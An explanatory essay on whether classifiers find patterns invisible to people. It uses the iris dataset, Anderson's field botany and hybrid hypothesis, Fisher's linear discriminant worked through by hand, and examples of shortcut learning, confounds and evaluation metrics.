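# Patterns that machine-learning classifiers find and people cannot see: the iris dataset and later cases

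## What a classifier learns, and what people may fail to see or say

The iris dataset is a table of 150 flowers from three species. The botanist Edgar Anderson collected the data, four measurements for each flower, and the statistician Ronald Fisher used them in 1936 to show how a formula could assign a flower to its species. Beginners in machine learning still practise on the table, and many of them also learn the story that the flowers look alike to people and only mathematics can tell them apart. *The Iris Dataset Story*, a student's web page, says that each flower "looked nearly identical to the naked eye". *Iris*, a page at Aalborg University, describes a distinguishing mark for one species but says that the irises otherwise "look pretty much alike".

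There is reason to doubt that story about irises. *The ‘iris’ data* (2016), a statistician's blog post, points out that Anderson himself wrote that the species have many distinguishing characteristics in the field. The story may still be right about other things. Models since trained on photographs and medical scans do seem to pick up differences nobody sees, but it is hard to establish that this is what happened in any given case.

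### Learning from labelled examples

A classifier is a rule, learned from examples, that assigns each new case to one of several classes. The usual way to get one is supervised learning, and a grocer with some watermelons is enough to show how it works. She wants to tell ripe melons from unripe ones without cutting them. So she taps six melons, writes down the pitch of the sound and the width of the pale patch where each melon lay on the ground, and then cuts all six open to see. (The numbers are invented.)

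| Melon | Pitch (Hz) | Patch (cm) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 4 | unripe |
| 2 | 180 | 7 | unripe |
| 3 | 170 | 5 | unripe |
| 4 | 150 | 6 | ripe |
| 5 | 140 | 9 | ripe |
| 6 | 130 | 8 | ripe |

A feature is any measurable property of an input that a classifier can use, whether or not people can see it. Here the features are pitch and patch width. The last column holds the labels, which are the recorded classes of the training examples. Fitting is a search through a family of rules for one that makes few mistakes on these rows. Suppose each rule in the family calls a melon ripe if its pitch is below a certain cut-off. A cut-off of 175 Hz misclassifies melon 3, and 145 Hz misclassifies melon 4. A cut-off of 160 Hz makes no mistakes, so the search selects it.

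The procedure uses no knowledge of melons. If the grocer had also recorded which crate each melon came in, and the crates happened to correlate with ripeness, the search could just as well have selected the crate column.

A perfect score on the six melons that produced the rule is weak evidence that the rule will work on other melons. The grocer needs held-out data, examples that she keeps out of training and uses only to test the classifier. She taps and cuts four more melons. Two are ripe, at 155 and 135 Hz, and two are unripe, at 185 and 145 Hz. The rule wrongly classifies the 145 Hz melon as ripe and gets the other three right, so its accuracy is 100% on the training data and 75% on the held-out data. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses the term "generalization gap" for the difference between a rule's error on the examples it came from and its error on cases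 in general. Four melons give only a rough estimate of that gap.

A neural network for photographs starts from pixel values instead of two columns of numbers, and fitting it adjusts a great many weights instead of one cut-off. In both cases, fitting favours whatever lowers the number of mistakes on the labelled examples.

### Accuracy and AUC

Most classifiers compute a score for each case and then apply a threshold to assign it to a class. Accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly, depends on the threshold. Many studies of what models can detect instead report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which does not depend on the threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

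Suppose a model gives three ripe melons the scores 0.45, 0.40 and 0.25, and two unripe melons the scores 0.30 and 0.10. The ripe melon has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a ripe and an unripe melon (the exception is 0.25 against 0.30), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A threshold of 0.5 classifies every melon as unripe, which gives an accuracy of 40%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 classifies four of the five melons correctly, which raises the accuracy to 80% but leaves the AUC unchanged.

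Accuracy can also be high when AUC is low. If 95 of 100 melons are ripe, a rule that gives every melon the same high score is right 95% of the time. But it can't tell ripe melons from unripe ones, so its AUC is 0.5, which *Classification*, a Google lesson for programmers, compares to flipping a coin.

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) evaluate ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Their data covered 894 women, 434 of them with malignant tumours, which makes 199,640 possible pairs of one malignant and one benign case. The AUC was 0.91, so in about 91% of those pairs the woman with the malignant tumour had the higher estimate. If every estimate were divided by 100, the order of the women and the AUC would stay the same, but no woman would qualify for advanced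 surgery at the commonly recommended threshold of 10%. An AUC of 0.91 therefore does not mean that 91% of patients are classified correctly. Van Calster and colleagues add that no AUC, however high, is enough to label a model useful, because the measure does not account for the harm done by each kind of mistake.

The two numbers also don't show that a model outperforms people. That requires a human baseline, which measures how well people do on the same inputs and the same question. Such baselines can be very low. In *A deep learning method for predicting knee osteoarthritis radiographic progression from MRI*, two radiologists used scans and clinical data to try to pick out the knees whose arthritis would get worse within 12 months. The junior radiologist reached an AUC of 0.58 and the senior one 0.60. Both concluded that their decision was virtually random for most pairs.

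### Four kinds of gap between model and person

The claim that people "cannot see" a difference may mean several things, and each meaning requires quite different evidence.

People may overlook a difference that they would easily see if someone pointed it out. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a model for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that had learned to recognise which hospital system a scan came from, for example by a metal token on the image. Combined with how common pneumonia was at each hospital, this was enough for reasonably good predictions. Any doctor can see the token, but a doctor looking for pneumonia has no reason to pay attention to it.

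Sometimes people see all the cues and know that they matter, but weigh them badly. A home buyer may notice the floor area, the street, the age of the roof and the fresh paint, and still give the paint far too much weight. A model fitted to past sales has an advantage because it calculates the paint's weight from those sales. Petal length is a similar cue. Anyone can see it, but few people can combine four measurements in their heads with the right weight on each.

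People also use knowledge that they cannot put into words. Most of us recognise a friend on the telephone from a single "hello", but hardly anyone can say what in the sound identified the friend. Someone with this ability needs no help sorting the voices, but she cannot state the rule she uses. A model has a modest advantage here because its rule is stored as numbers that other people can copy and test, even if they can't understand the rule by reading them.

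Finally, a difference may be invisible even after training. A television remote flashes infrared light when someone presses a button, and people can't learn to see it, though many phone cameras detect it. Digital images can contain patterns that are nearly as hard to see, such as variation between neighboring pixels that is too fine or too faint for the eye. Geirhos and colleagues include some high-frequency patterns that are "almost invisible to the human eye" among the features that networks exploit.

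The claim that a difference is invisible is the strongest of these and the hardest to support, because it requires showing that people still fail after practising with someone telling them the right answers. The two radiologists' near-chance scores are equally compatible with a difference in the scans that people cannot see and with one that nobody had ever pointed out to them. The conclusion can also change if someone later works out where to look and the difference turns out to have been merely unnoticed.

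### Where the labels come from

Suppose the grocer had labelled the six melons by her own judgement instead of cutting them open. A classifier trained on those labels could at best agree with her. It might be faster and more consistent, but she could already make the distinction herself. Labels of this kind are common. In Google's introductory example of a spam detector, they come from users who have marked individual emails as spam. Cutting the melons open gives labels that do not depend on anyone's opinion of the outside. A classifier trained on these can be more accurate than the grocer, and may use a feature she never thought about.

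Labels from an independent record are often harder to get. According to National Academies slides on a study of knee pain, every hospital's image archive has X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation, but X-rays with the patient's own experience of pain are much harder to find. The researchers found some and trained a model to predict the pain from the image. If they had trained it on radiologists' severity grades, it would have learned to reproduce those grades. Adjusting for the standard grade, which radiologists assign by looking, shrank the gap in pain scores between racial groups by 9%, while adjusting for the model's measure shrank it by 43%. The X-rays evidently held information about pain that the standard grade leaves out, although the researchers could not say which features of the knee carried it.

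In Scientific American, Andrea Vedaldi, a computer scientist at Oxford, described a thought experiment in which a network is trained on old mammograms, labelled by whether each woman later developed breast cancer. The network might learn to respond to markers in apparently healthy tissue, "features that we don't know about". A network trained on photographs of the retina, labelled with the patient's sex from a database, might also learn features that people don't know about.

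If people made the labels by eye, then people can draw the distinction, but a classifier trained on those labels may use different features to draw it. A person labels a photograph "cow" because of the cow, while the classifier may rely on the grass. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that fail to recognize cows at the beach for this reason.

### Confounds, shortcuts and shifts

Independent records also have a weakness, because they reflect everything that happened to the people in them. *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) retells a 2015 case in which Caruana and colleagues wanted to help a hospital decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which to treat as outpatients. Their model predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.857, but it also gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying. This matched the records, because doctors had treated the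 asthmatic patients more aggressively and more of them had survived, but it would have been dangerous to use it to decide whom to send home. The researchers could inspect and edit the model, so they were able to remove the asthma association before anyone used it.

The extra treatment in this story is a confound, meaning something that varies with the class in the data but is not what the classifier's makers want it to detect. The word has a narrower meaning in the study of causes, where a confounder is a common cause that makes two things correlated. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, recommends keeping to the narrow meaning, but much machine-learning research uses the word loosely.

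Some confounds come from the world, and others from the way someone gathered the data. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so a classifier for waterbirds and landbirds can classify many pictures correctly from the background alone. If only the waterbird pictures had a photographer's signature, that would be an accident of how someone collected them. What counts as a confound also depends on the purpose. According to the survey, for someone who wants to classify birds by habitat, the bird is a distraction from the relevant feature, which is the water.

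A shortcut is a confound that a classifier relies on, so that it scores well for the wrong reason. Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example with pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network learned to sort them and did well on held-out images. When the researchers changed the positions, its performance dropped to random guessing, because it had learned to sort the objects by position rather than shape. At least three rules would have worked on the original pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Held-out data from the same collection cannot separate these rules, because it contains the same confounds. A high score on such data shows that the classifier found some real regularity, but not which one.

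Animals take shortcuts as well. Geirhos and colleagues relate an anecdote, from a personal communication, about rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in the walls' colour, which was astonishing because rats have poor colour vision. Anyone who hears that a model has superhuman eyesight should probably first ask whether it is using some other cue.

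A distribution shift, a difference between a classifier's training data and the data people later use it on, exposed the network in the toy example. The pneumonia model that could recognise hospitals did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. Medical statisticians deliberately look for such failures. They distinguish internal validation, which uses held-out data from the same population, from external validation, which uses people from another place, time or setting. ADNEX was trained on data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and its AUC of 0.91 came from an external test on women recruited between 2015 and 2019. A drop in performance on new data is a good reason to look for a shortcut, but it does not prove there was one, because the new cases may be harder.

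A saliency map is a picture marking the parts of an input that most affected a classifier's output. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* covers work in which DeGrave and colleagues had radiologists examine such maps for lung images, to judge whether a model was relying on things like arrows, side markers and the borders of the image. Maps work well for this because an arrow is easy to recognise once it is highlighted. They are much less useful when people cannot see the difference the classifier uses. A map marks a place without identifying the property that mattered there, so a radiologist looking at a highlighted patch of lung may learn where the difference is and still be unable to see it.

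## The iris flowers and how botanists told them apart

Edgar Anderson, a geneticist at the Missouri Botanical Garden in St. Louis, measured the three irises and wrote down how he told them apart. *The Species Problem in Iris* (Anderson, 1936) gives a key for identifying the species and a long description of each. Anderson had little trouble identifying living plants, but he did have trouble with dried ones, and the four measurements did not help with those.

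### The plants in the table

Setosa and versicolor grew together in a pasture near Ile Verte, Quebec, where Anderson measured 50 plants of each. The 50 virginica plants came from a different colony. Fisher first published the measurements of all 150 plants in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems* (1936).

Each row gives the length and width of a sepal and of a petal, in centimetres. In many flowers the sepals are the small green leaves around the bud. An iris has large coloured sepals that spread outwards, and most people would probably call them petals. The true petals are smaller and stand in the middle.

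Because the virginica plants grew somewhere else, place is a confound in this table. A classifier that separates virginica from versicolor could in principle be detecting differences between the sites rather than the species. Anderson found striking differences between colonies of the same species, even within one region. But he also had average flowers from 31 colonies of virginica and 18 of versicolor, and these showed, as the 150 rows alone could not, that the gap between the species was much wider than the differences among colonies.

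### Marks on the living plant

Setosa is the easy one. Its petals are little more than bristles, under 2 cm long in Anderson's key, while the other two species have broad, flat petals of more than 2.5 cm. Versicolor and virginica, the two "blue flags", are much more alike. These are the main differences that Anderson listed:

| Part of the plant | Versicolor | Virginica |
|---|---|---|
| Petals | 2–5 cm long; sepals about 1.4 times as long | 3–7 cm long and broader; sepals about 1.2 times as long |
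| Base of the sepal's blade | At most a dull greenish-yellow spot, with hairs that show only under a lens | Bright yellow patch, with hairs visible to the naked eye |
| Inside of the flower tube | No comparable scent noted | Spongy, with a sickly sweet scent |
| Bracts (papery leaves below the flower) | Dark, glossy edges | Same texture and colour throughout |
| Ripe seed capsule | Opens with little or no bending back; usually lasts into winter | Bends strongly back as it opens; often rots before the seeds are ripe |
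| Seeds | D-shaped, glossy, evenly pitted | Round or D-shaped, corky, unevenly pitted |

Anderson wrote that the shape of the petals and sepals, the shape of the flower tube and the glands inside it were each enough on their own to identify the species. In the field he used the larger petals, the yellow patch and the scent. Of all these marks, Fisher's table includes only the size of the petals and sepals.

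Naturalists still use much the same features. Minnesota Wildflowers' *Iris virginica (Southern Blueflag)* separates the species by the length of the petals relative to the sepals, the colour of the throat and the strength of the stalk, which in virginica often falls over during flowering. In *Distinguishing Virginica from Versicolor?*, a reply on a gardeners' mailing list, Zera recommends checking whether the ovary sticks out. This is easy to see even in photographs, and it worked for all of Zera's pictures of wild irises in Michigan.

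Anderson could even tell individual plants apart. He wrote that a swamp full of irises "at first glance seems so uniform", but after a little study he could pick out a plant with brown spots on its sepals, another with wine-coloured flowers, and another with deep notches in its petals.

Anderson studied two exceptions on the north shore of Lake Michigan, colonies where versicolor and virginica had crossed. Every plant in one of them, near Engadine, resembled the hybrids he had bred in his own plots. Anyone would struggle to assign those plants to a species, because they belonged to neither. But even around the Great Lakes, most colonies contained only one species.

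Before Anderson started, botanists had also mistakenly treated two of these species as one. In the memoir *Edgar Anderson*, his fellow botanist Stebbins (1978) explains that Anderson chose versicolor because he thought it was a clearly defined species. He soon found that the "versicolor" in the manuals was two species, which he could easily tell apart after some preliminary analysis. Linnaeus had named both in 1753, so the distinction was already on record when later botanists merged them. This is the closest the history comes to the popular story, but a botanist corrected the mistake years before Fisher published his formula.

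### The trouble with dried flowers

Blue flags were difficult to work with in herbaria, the collections of pressed, dried plants that botanists keep. Anderson wrote that in the herbarium the two species "seem to be under a special curse". Virginica's flowers wilt very quickly, and pressing leaves them so thin that they fall apart. Boiling them hardly helped. He called flower measurements from dried specimens "completely unreliable in these species" and mostly left them out of his identification key.

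The seeds and capsules would have been the next best evidence, but few collectors had any from virginica. Its stems are weak and it grows in wet places, so by September the pods are often lying on the ground, black and half rotten. Anderson wrote that herbarium specimens of virginica capsules did not exist, apart from special collections that he and a few other iris specialists had made. The remaining evidence was the bracts, which keep their dark or plain edges when dry, and, in well-preserved specimens, the hairs on the sepal.

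A formula based on petal and sepal size would therefore have failed on the specimens that botanists struggled to identify, because the measurements must come from fresh flowers. Anyone with a fresh flower can look for the yellow patch instead.

### What the measurements were for

Anderson had set out to show how one blue flag had gradually evolved from the other. After five years of measuring, he gave up the idea. Each species varied a great deal, but never in the direction of the other. He compared the two species to two old English villages, one built of limestone and the other of sandstone, where no two houses in a village are alike but all are built of the same stone.

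He turned instead to amphidiploidy, in which two species cross and the hybrid's chromosomes then double. A hybrid between species is often sterile because chromosomes have to pair up when a plant makes pollen and egg cells, and those from different species may be too unlike to pair. If an accident of cell division doubles the whole set, each chromosome has a partner again. The plant becomes fertile and breeds true, so a new species can appear suddenly. One known case was a greenhouse primrose, *Primula kewensis*. Its parents each have nine pairs of chromosomes, and the fertile hybrid has 18.

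Anderson hypothesized that versicolor arose in this way from setosa and virginica, before or between the ice ages. The chromosome counts fit this hypothesis. Setosa has 38 chromosomes, virginica 70 to 72, and versicolor 106 to 108. A hybrid receives half of each parent's chromosomes, so 19 from setosa and 35 from virginica make 54, and doubling gives 108.

The hypothesis also helped Anderson find a new variety of iris. Versicolor was intermediate between its supposed parents in most respects, but three of its traits did not fit the setosa that grows in eastern Canada. If the hypothesis was right, the setosa parent must have had branched stems, brown papery bracts, and flower stalks longer than the bracts. Anderson searched the herbarium specimens and found eight plants with all three traits. All eight came from the interior of Alaska, close to the former edge of the continental ice sheet,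 where geologists would have expected survivors of the old population.

The measurements came in because the counts led to a prediction about size. By Anderson's reckoning, versicolor had received two doses of virginica and one of setosa. If every dose has the same effect, the average versicolor flower should lie two thirds of the way from setosa to virginica:

versicolor = (setosa + 2 × virginica) / 3

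Mardia (2023), in *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*, gives the average measurements for each species. Putting them into the formula produces these predictions, in centimetres:

| Measurement | Setosa | Virginica | Versicolor, predicted | Versicolor, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 5.01 | 6.59 | 6.06 | 5.94 |
| Sepal width | 3.43 | 2.97 | 3.13 | 2.77 |
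| Petal length | 1.46 | 5.55 | 4.19 | 4.26 |
| Petal width | 0.25 | 2.03 | 1.43 | 1.33 |

Petal length is very close to the prediction. Sepal width does not fit at all because, as Fisher also noticed, versicolor's sepals are narrower on average than those of either parent.

To test the prediction, Fisher combined all four measurements into one weighted sum that separates the species well, then checked where versicolor's average fell on that scale. In Mardia's recalculation, setosa averages −10.8, versicolor 22.9 and virginica 38.2. Two thirds of the way from setosa to virginica is 21.9. Versicolor is therefore about 2.2 times as far from setosa as from virginica, and Fisher, in a passage that *The ‘iris’ data* reproduces, described the differences as "remarkably closely in the ratio 2 : 1". The departure from 2 to 1 was about 1.4 times its standard error (a measure of how much chance alone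 would shift the result), which was too small to reject the hypothesis.

That result is good evidence against a halfway position but only modest evidence for a hybrid origin. A third species could fall two-thirds of the way between two others for reasons other than hybridization. The setosa plants in the table also belonged to the small variety from eastern Canada, which Anderson had argued was not the parent. The chromosome counts and the Alaskan specimens seem more persuasive than the flower measurements.

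Direct evidence came 71 years later, when Lim, Matyasek and colleagues (2007), in *Parental origin and genome evolution in the allopolyploid Iris versicolor*, used DNA probes to identify which parent each of versicolor's chromosomes came from. They found that versicolor had inherited both parental sets, one from an ancestor of virginica and the other from an ancestor of setosa, and concluded that Anderson was right. Some of the setosa DNA has since disappeared. For instance, in one group of genes that cells use to build ribosomes, every copy in versicolor comes from the virginica side.

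### A puzzle that botanists did not have

Most students never hear about the hybrid. They get the 150 rows and are asked for a rule to identify the species of a new flower. In *The ‘iris’ data*, the statistician Thomas Lumley calls this "pseudocontext", a term from education for an exercise with a realistic setting but a question nobody in that setting needed to answer. Lumley also thinks the dataset is a bad example for modern machine learning. It has few flowers and few measurements, and the groups differ very markedly, so a method's success on it is a poor guide to its performance on large problems.

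In *Give Your Statistician Colleague Iris Bulbs for Their House Warming!*, Cook (2019) told a statistics conference, "The task was never to distinguish between all three species!" She warned her colleagues that using the irises in class would make them look unqualified to teach it, and that using them in publications would make their method look useless. She suggested fresh, local data instead, such as election results or counts from pedestrian sensors.

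Both critics are right about Anderson. In a doctoral thesis on irises, Cornman (2006) also says that Anderson collected the measurements to show that versicolor was intermediate between its supposed parents but still distinct. But the critics slightly understate Fisher's interest in classification. According to Mardia, Fisher asked which weighted sum of the measurements would best discriminate between two of the species, and calculated how often it would misclassify a plant. Fisher later described the paper as a worked example, from plant taxonomy, of where such a function would be useful. So he did want to show how to separate species by measurement, though he didn't need the method to identify these plants.

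Versicolor and virginica are also hard to tell apart from the four measurements alone. Plant 71 in Fisher's table is a versicolor with a sepal of 5.9 by 3.2 cm and a petal of 4.8 by 1.8 cm. Plant 139 is a virginica with a sepal of 6.0 by 3.0 cm and the same petal measurements. Nobody could confidently tell these two apart from those numbers, and Fisher's weighted sum classifies both as virginica. *Iris*, the dataset's entry in a machine-learning archive at the University of California, Irvine, notes that setosa is linearly separable from the other two species, meaning that some weighted sum with a cut-off separates it without error. No weighted sum separates versicolor from virginica without error.

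People who have never studied irises could easily mistake the two blue flags for one kind of flower, even when looking at both. Friends of Eloise Butler, a page about the plants in a wildflower garden, says that the only visual difference between them is in the yellow signal area and the veins around it. Anderson would have disagreed that this was the only difference.

None of this is a human baseline, because Anderson could examine the whole plant, while the classifier uses only four measurements. A fair test would give people the same four measurements, let them practise on some rows with the species named, and score them on the rest. They might well do worse than a formula. The irises are a reasonable example of cues that people can see but weigh badly, and of differences that people overlook until someone points them out, such as the yellow patch.

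Anderson identified the plants before Fisher had a formula, so a classifier trained on the table learns to reproduce a botanist's identifications. The irises therefore cannot illustrate a difference that people are unable to see. They are also not much use as an example of knowledge that people cannot put into words, because Anderson filled pages with distinguishing features that others could check. He found one impression hard to phrase, which was that versicolor often reminded him of virginica, but virginica never reminded him of versicolor. He eventually explained this with the hybrid hypothesis, under which versicolor is virginica "plus something else".

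## The iris classifier worked through with numbers

Eight years before Fisher published his formula, Anderson tried to separate the two blue flags by measurement and found that no single measurement was enough. His study, in the Annals of the Missouri Botanical Garden (1928), compares five petals from each species. A botanist can sort them by shape, because versicolor's petals are broadest nearer the base and virginica's nearer the tip. Virginica's petals are usually wider, but the widths overlap. One of the five virginica petals was only 1.4 cm wide, while one of the versicolor petals was 1.5 cm. Anderson thought that only a "complex ratio" of several measurements would express the difference in numbers, and that calculating it was too slow for everyday botany.

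Anderson drew diagrams instead. Each "ideograph" shows a white petal on top of a black sepal, both drawn to the flower's own length and width, so a reader sees all four measurements at once. He laid out ideographs of 20 flowers from each of 16 colonies and found the species "completely and absolutely distinct". This is the nearest thing to a human baseline for Fisher's four measurements, but it is a rough one because Anderson was comparing whole colonies whose species he already knew, which is easier than naming the species of one flower.

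Fisher's method does the combining by arithmetic, and it is simple enough to check by hand.

### Choosing the weights

A linear discriminant gives each flower a score by multiplying each of its measurements by a weight and adding the results. The weights are chosen to separate the classes as far as possible relative to the spread within them.

Fisher looked for the weights that make the difference between two species' average scores largest relative to the standard deviation of the scores within a species, which is roughly their typical distance from the average. The standard deviation is needed because multiplying every weight by ten makes the difference ten times larger. It also spreads the scores within each species ten times as far, so the flowers are no easier to sort.

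Two measurements, sepal length and petal length, are enough to show the calculation. Virginica's sepals are on average 0.65 cm longer than versicolor's, and its petals 1.29 cm longer. Within a species, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is about 0.335 for sepal length and 0.263 for petal length. The covariance, which measures how much the two lengths rise and fall together, is high, at 0.243, because a large flower tends to have both long sepals and long petals.

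Let *a* be the weight on sepal length and *b* the weight on petal length. Then:

difference between average scores = 0.65*a* + 1.29*b*

variance of scores within a species = 0.335*a*² + 2 × 0.243*ab* + 0.263*b*²

At the best weights, a slight change in either one no longer improves the ratio. With a little calculus, that condition becomes one equation for each weight:

0.335*a* + 0.243*b* = 0.65

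0.243*a* + 0.263*b* = 1.29

The solution is *a* = −4.9 and *b* = 9.4. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so the best score is roughly petal length minus half of sepal length.

Sepal length has a minus sign, even though virginica has the longer sepals, because it is also a guide to the overall size of the flower. A long petal is weak evidence for virginica in a large flower and stronger evidence in a small one, and subtracting half the sepal length allows for this. The averages of the two species are 2.5 standard deviations apart on petal length alone and 3.0 apart on the corrected score. Reading the weights as a description of the plants would lead to the false conclusion that virginica has short sepals.

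The same steps work for any number of measurements. Write **d** for the list of differences between the two species' averages, S for the table of variances and covariances within species, and **w** for the weights. The quantity to maximise, squared so that its sign does not matter, is

(**w** · **d**)² / (**w**ᵀS**w**)

Its slope is zero when S**w** is a multiple of **d**, so the best weights are **w** = S⁻¹**d**, or any multiple of them. Cook gives this formula for setosa and versicolor, the two species that grew together. After she puts the four measurements on a common scale, petal length has a weight of 3.1 and sepal length only −0.2, so the petal measurements contribute most to separating that pair.

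### Scoring flowers by hand

With three species, the ratio becomes the spread between the three species' averages relative to the spread within the species. Statisticians worked out the general solution only after 1936. Mardia gives the resulting weights for the iris data, shown here beside each species' average measurements in centimetres.

| Measurement | Weight | Setosa | Versicolor | Virginica |
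|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 0.83 | 5.006 | 5.936 | 6.588 |
| Sepal width | 1.53 | 3.428 | 2.770 | 2.974 |
| Petal length | −2.20 | 1.462 | 4.260 | 5.552 |
| Petal width | −2.81 | 0.246 | 1.326 | 2.026 |
| **Average score** | | **5.49** | **−3.93** | **−7.89** |

Mardia prints the last weight as plus 2.81, which must be a misprint. With a plus sign, the average scores would be 3.52 for versicolor and 3.50 for virginica, too close to separate the two species.

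The rule assigns each flower to the species with the nearest average score, so the cutoffs lie halfway between neighbouring averages, at 0.78 and −5.91. It classifies a flower as setosa if it scores above 0.78, virginica if it scores below −5.91, and versicolor if it scores in between.

Flower 113 in Fisher's table is a fairly typical virginica. Its sepal measures 6.8 by 3.0 cm and its petal 5.5 by 2.1 cm, so its score is

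0.83 × 6.8 + 1.53 × 3.0 − 2.20 × 5.5 − 2.81 × 2.1 = 5.64 + 4.59 − 12.10 − 5.90 = −7.77

This is far below the cut, and the rule correctly classifies the flower as a virginica. Most flowers are as easy to classify. The table below adds the two that the rule gets wrong, 73 and 84, and three that it only just gets right.

| Flower | True species | Sepal (cm) | Petal (cm) | Score | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
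| 113 | Virginica | 6.8 × 3.0 | 5.5 × 2.1 | −7.77 | Virginica |
| 84 | Versicolor | 6.0 × 2.7 | 5.1 × 1.6 | −6.61 | Virginica (wrong) |
| 139 | Virginica | 6.0 × 3.0 | 4.8 × 1.8 | −6.05 | Virginica |
| 73 | Versicolor | 6.3 × 2.5 | 4.9 × 1.5 | −5.94 | Virginica (wrong) |
| 134 | Virginica | 6.3 × 2.8 | 5.1 × 1.5 | −5.92 | Virginica |
| 71 | Versicolor | 5.9 × 3.2 | 4.8 × 1.8 | −5.83 | Versicolor |

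Flower 84 is a clear mistake. Its petal is the longest of any versicolor in the table, but the flower is of ordinary size. Flower 73 is on the wrong side by only 0.03, and flower 134 is on the right side by 0.01. One extra millimetre of petal length lowers the score by 0.22, and the table gives lengths only to the nearest millimetre, so with slightly different rounding the rule could easily have made one mistake or four.

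Theory also predicts about two mistakes. On this scale the scores within a species have a standard deviation of about 1, so each cut between the blue flags is about two standard deviations from the average on either side. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 2.4% of each species should fall beyond the cut, or two or three flowers in 100. Fisher assumed a bell curve when he calculated error rates. Mardia tested that assumption by checking whether the measurements were lopsided or had unusually heavy tails, and found no significant departure from a bell curve in any of the three species.

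The lowest setosa score is 3.55 and the highest versicolor score is −1.63, so no setosa comes close to a cut. The online archive entry for the data, *Iris*, has well-known errors in the figures for flowers 35 and 38, but they do no harm here because both flowers are setosas.

These are still scores on the training data, because the same 150 flowers determined the weights. A sum with four weights has little capacity to memorise 150 flowers, so new flowers from the same places would probably give similar results. Flowers from other places might not.

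### Rules that need only a ruler

A much simpler rule does nearly as well. Any flower with a petal shorter than 2.5 cm counts as a setosa, which is right every time. Each remaining flower counts as a virginica if its petal is at least 1.8 cm wide, and as a versicolor if it is narrower. This rule misclassifies six of the 150 flowers: one versicolor with a wide petal (flower 71) and five virginicas with narrow ones.

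The next table compares several other simple rules for the second step with the weighted sums, including the one Fisher used to test the hybrid hypothesis. All of them separate setosa perfectly, so the only mistakes are between the blue flags.

| Rule for the two blue flags | Mistakes in 150 | Flowers it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First discriminant (the weights above) | 2 | 73, 84 |
| Fisher's own sum, cut halfway between the averages | 2 | 71, 84 |
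| Versicolor if the petal is under 5.0 cm long and under 1.7 cm wide | 3 | 71, 78, 84 |
| Virginica if the petal is at least 1.8 cm wide | 6 | 71, 107, 120, 130, 134, 135 |
| Virginica if the petal is at least 4.8 cm long | 7 | 53, 71, 73, 77, 78, 84, 107 |
| Virginica if the sepal is less than 1.295 times as long as the petal | 8 | 56, 67, 71, 73, 84, 85, 91, 142 |

The third rule makes only one more mistake than the discriminant, and anyone could apply it in a field with a ruler. Its accuracy is partly due to hindsight, since its cuts were chosen to work best on these same flowers. The same is true to some degree of every rule in the table.

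Without the petal measurements, the task is much harder. Mardia tried four methods on the sepal measurements alone. Fisher's linear rule classified 117 of the 150 flowers correctly. A classification tree, which makes a series of single cuts, got 119 right. A maximum-likelihood rule, which picks the species that would make the flower's measurements most probable, got 120. A kernel classifier, which predicts a flower's species from training flowers with similar measurements, did best with 127. That figure is probably too high, because each flower counts among its own neighbours when the test uses the training data. Even so, the kernel classifier made 23 mistakes, compared with six for a single cut on petal width.

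### Sorting the flowers without labels

All these rules depend on labels. It is natural to ask whether the three species would emerge from the measurements without them.

Clustering methods look for groups in data that has no labels. One of the most common is k-means. To look for three groups, it starts with three provisional centres, assigns each flower to the nearest one, and then moves each centre to the average of the flowers assigned to it. It repeats these steps until no flower changes group. On the iris measurements it usually settles on these groups:

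| | Setosa | Versicolor | Virginica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 48 | 14 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 2 | 36 |

K-means groups all the setosas correctly but puts 16 of the blue flags with the wrong species, more than twice as many mistakes as the single cut on petal width. This happens because k-means uses ordinary distance, in which a centimetre of sepal length counts as much as a centimetre of petal width. The blue flags differ a lot in overall size, so the method mostly divides them into smaller and larger flowers. It puts 14 small virginicas with the versicolors and two large versicolors (53 and 78) with the virginicas.

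The linear discriminant can ignore overall size because the labels show that size varies within each species as well as between them. K-means doesn't use labels, so it can't distinguish these two kinds of variation.

The procedure also found three groups only because someone set it to find three. When set to find two, k-means puts the setosas together with the three versicolors that have the shortest petals, and everything else in the other group. A plot of the measurements shows one obvious gap, between setosa and the rest, and nothing comparable between versicolor and virginica. More flexible methods, which allow for elongated clusters, recover the species better if the number of clusters is specified. But a person who had only the measurements would have good reason to report two kinds of iris.

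### Equally good rules, different stories

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different rules like these can be about equally accurate. Suppose a researcher has 30 variables and wants the best formula that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting formulas are almost exactly as accurate as the best. The researcher would draw a different conclusion from each about which variables matter. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events.

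The three iris rules are about equally accurate but describe virginica differently. The petal-width rule defines it as an iris with wide petals, and the petal-length rule as one with long petals. Under the ratio rule, size is irrelevant and only the petal's length relative to the sepal's matters. The rules make six, seven and eight mistakes, respectively, in 150 flowers. These differences are too small to show which description is right, especially since rounding alone could move several flowers across a cutoff.

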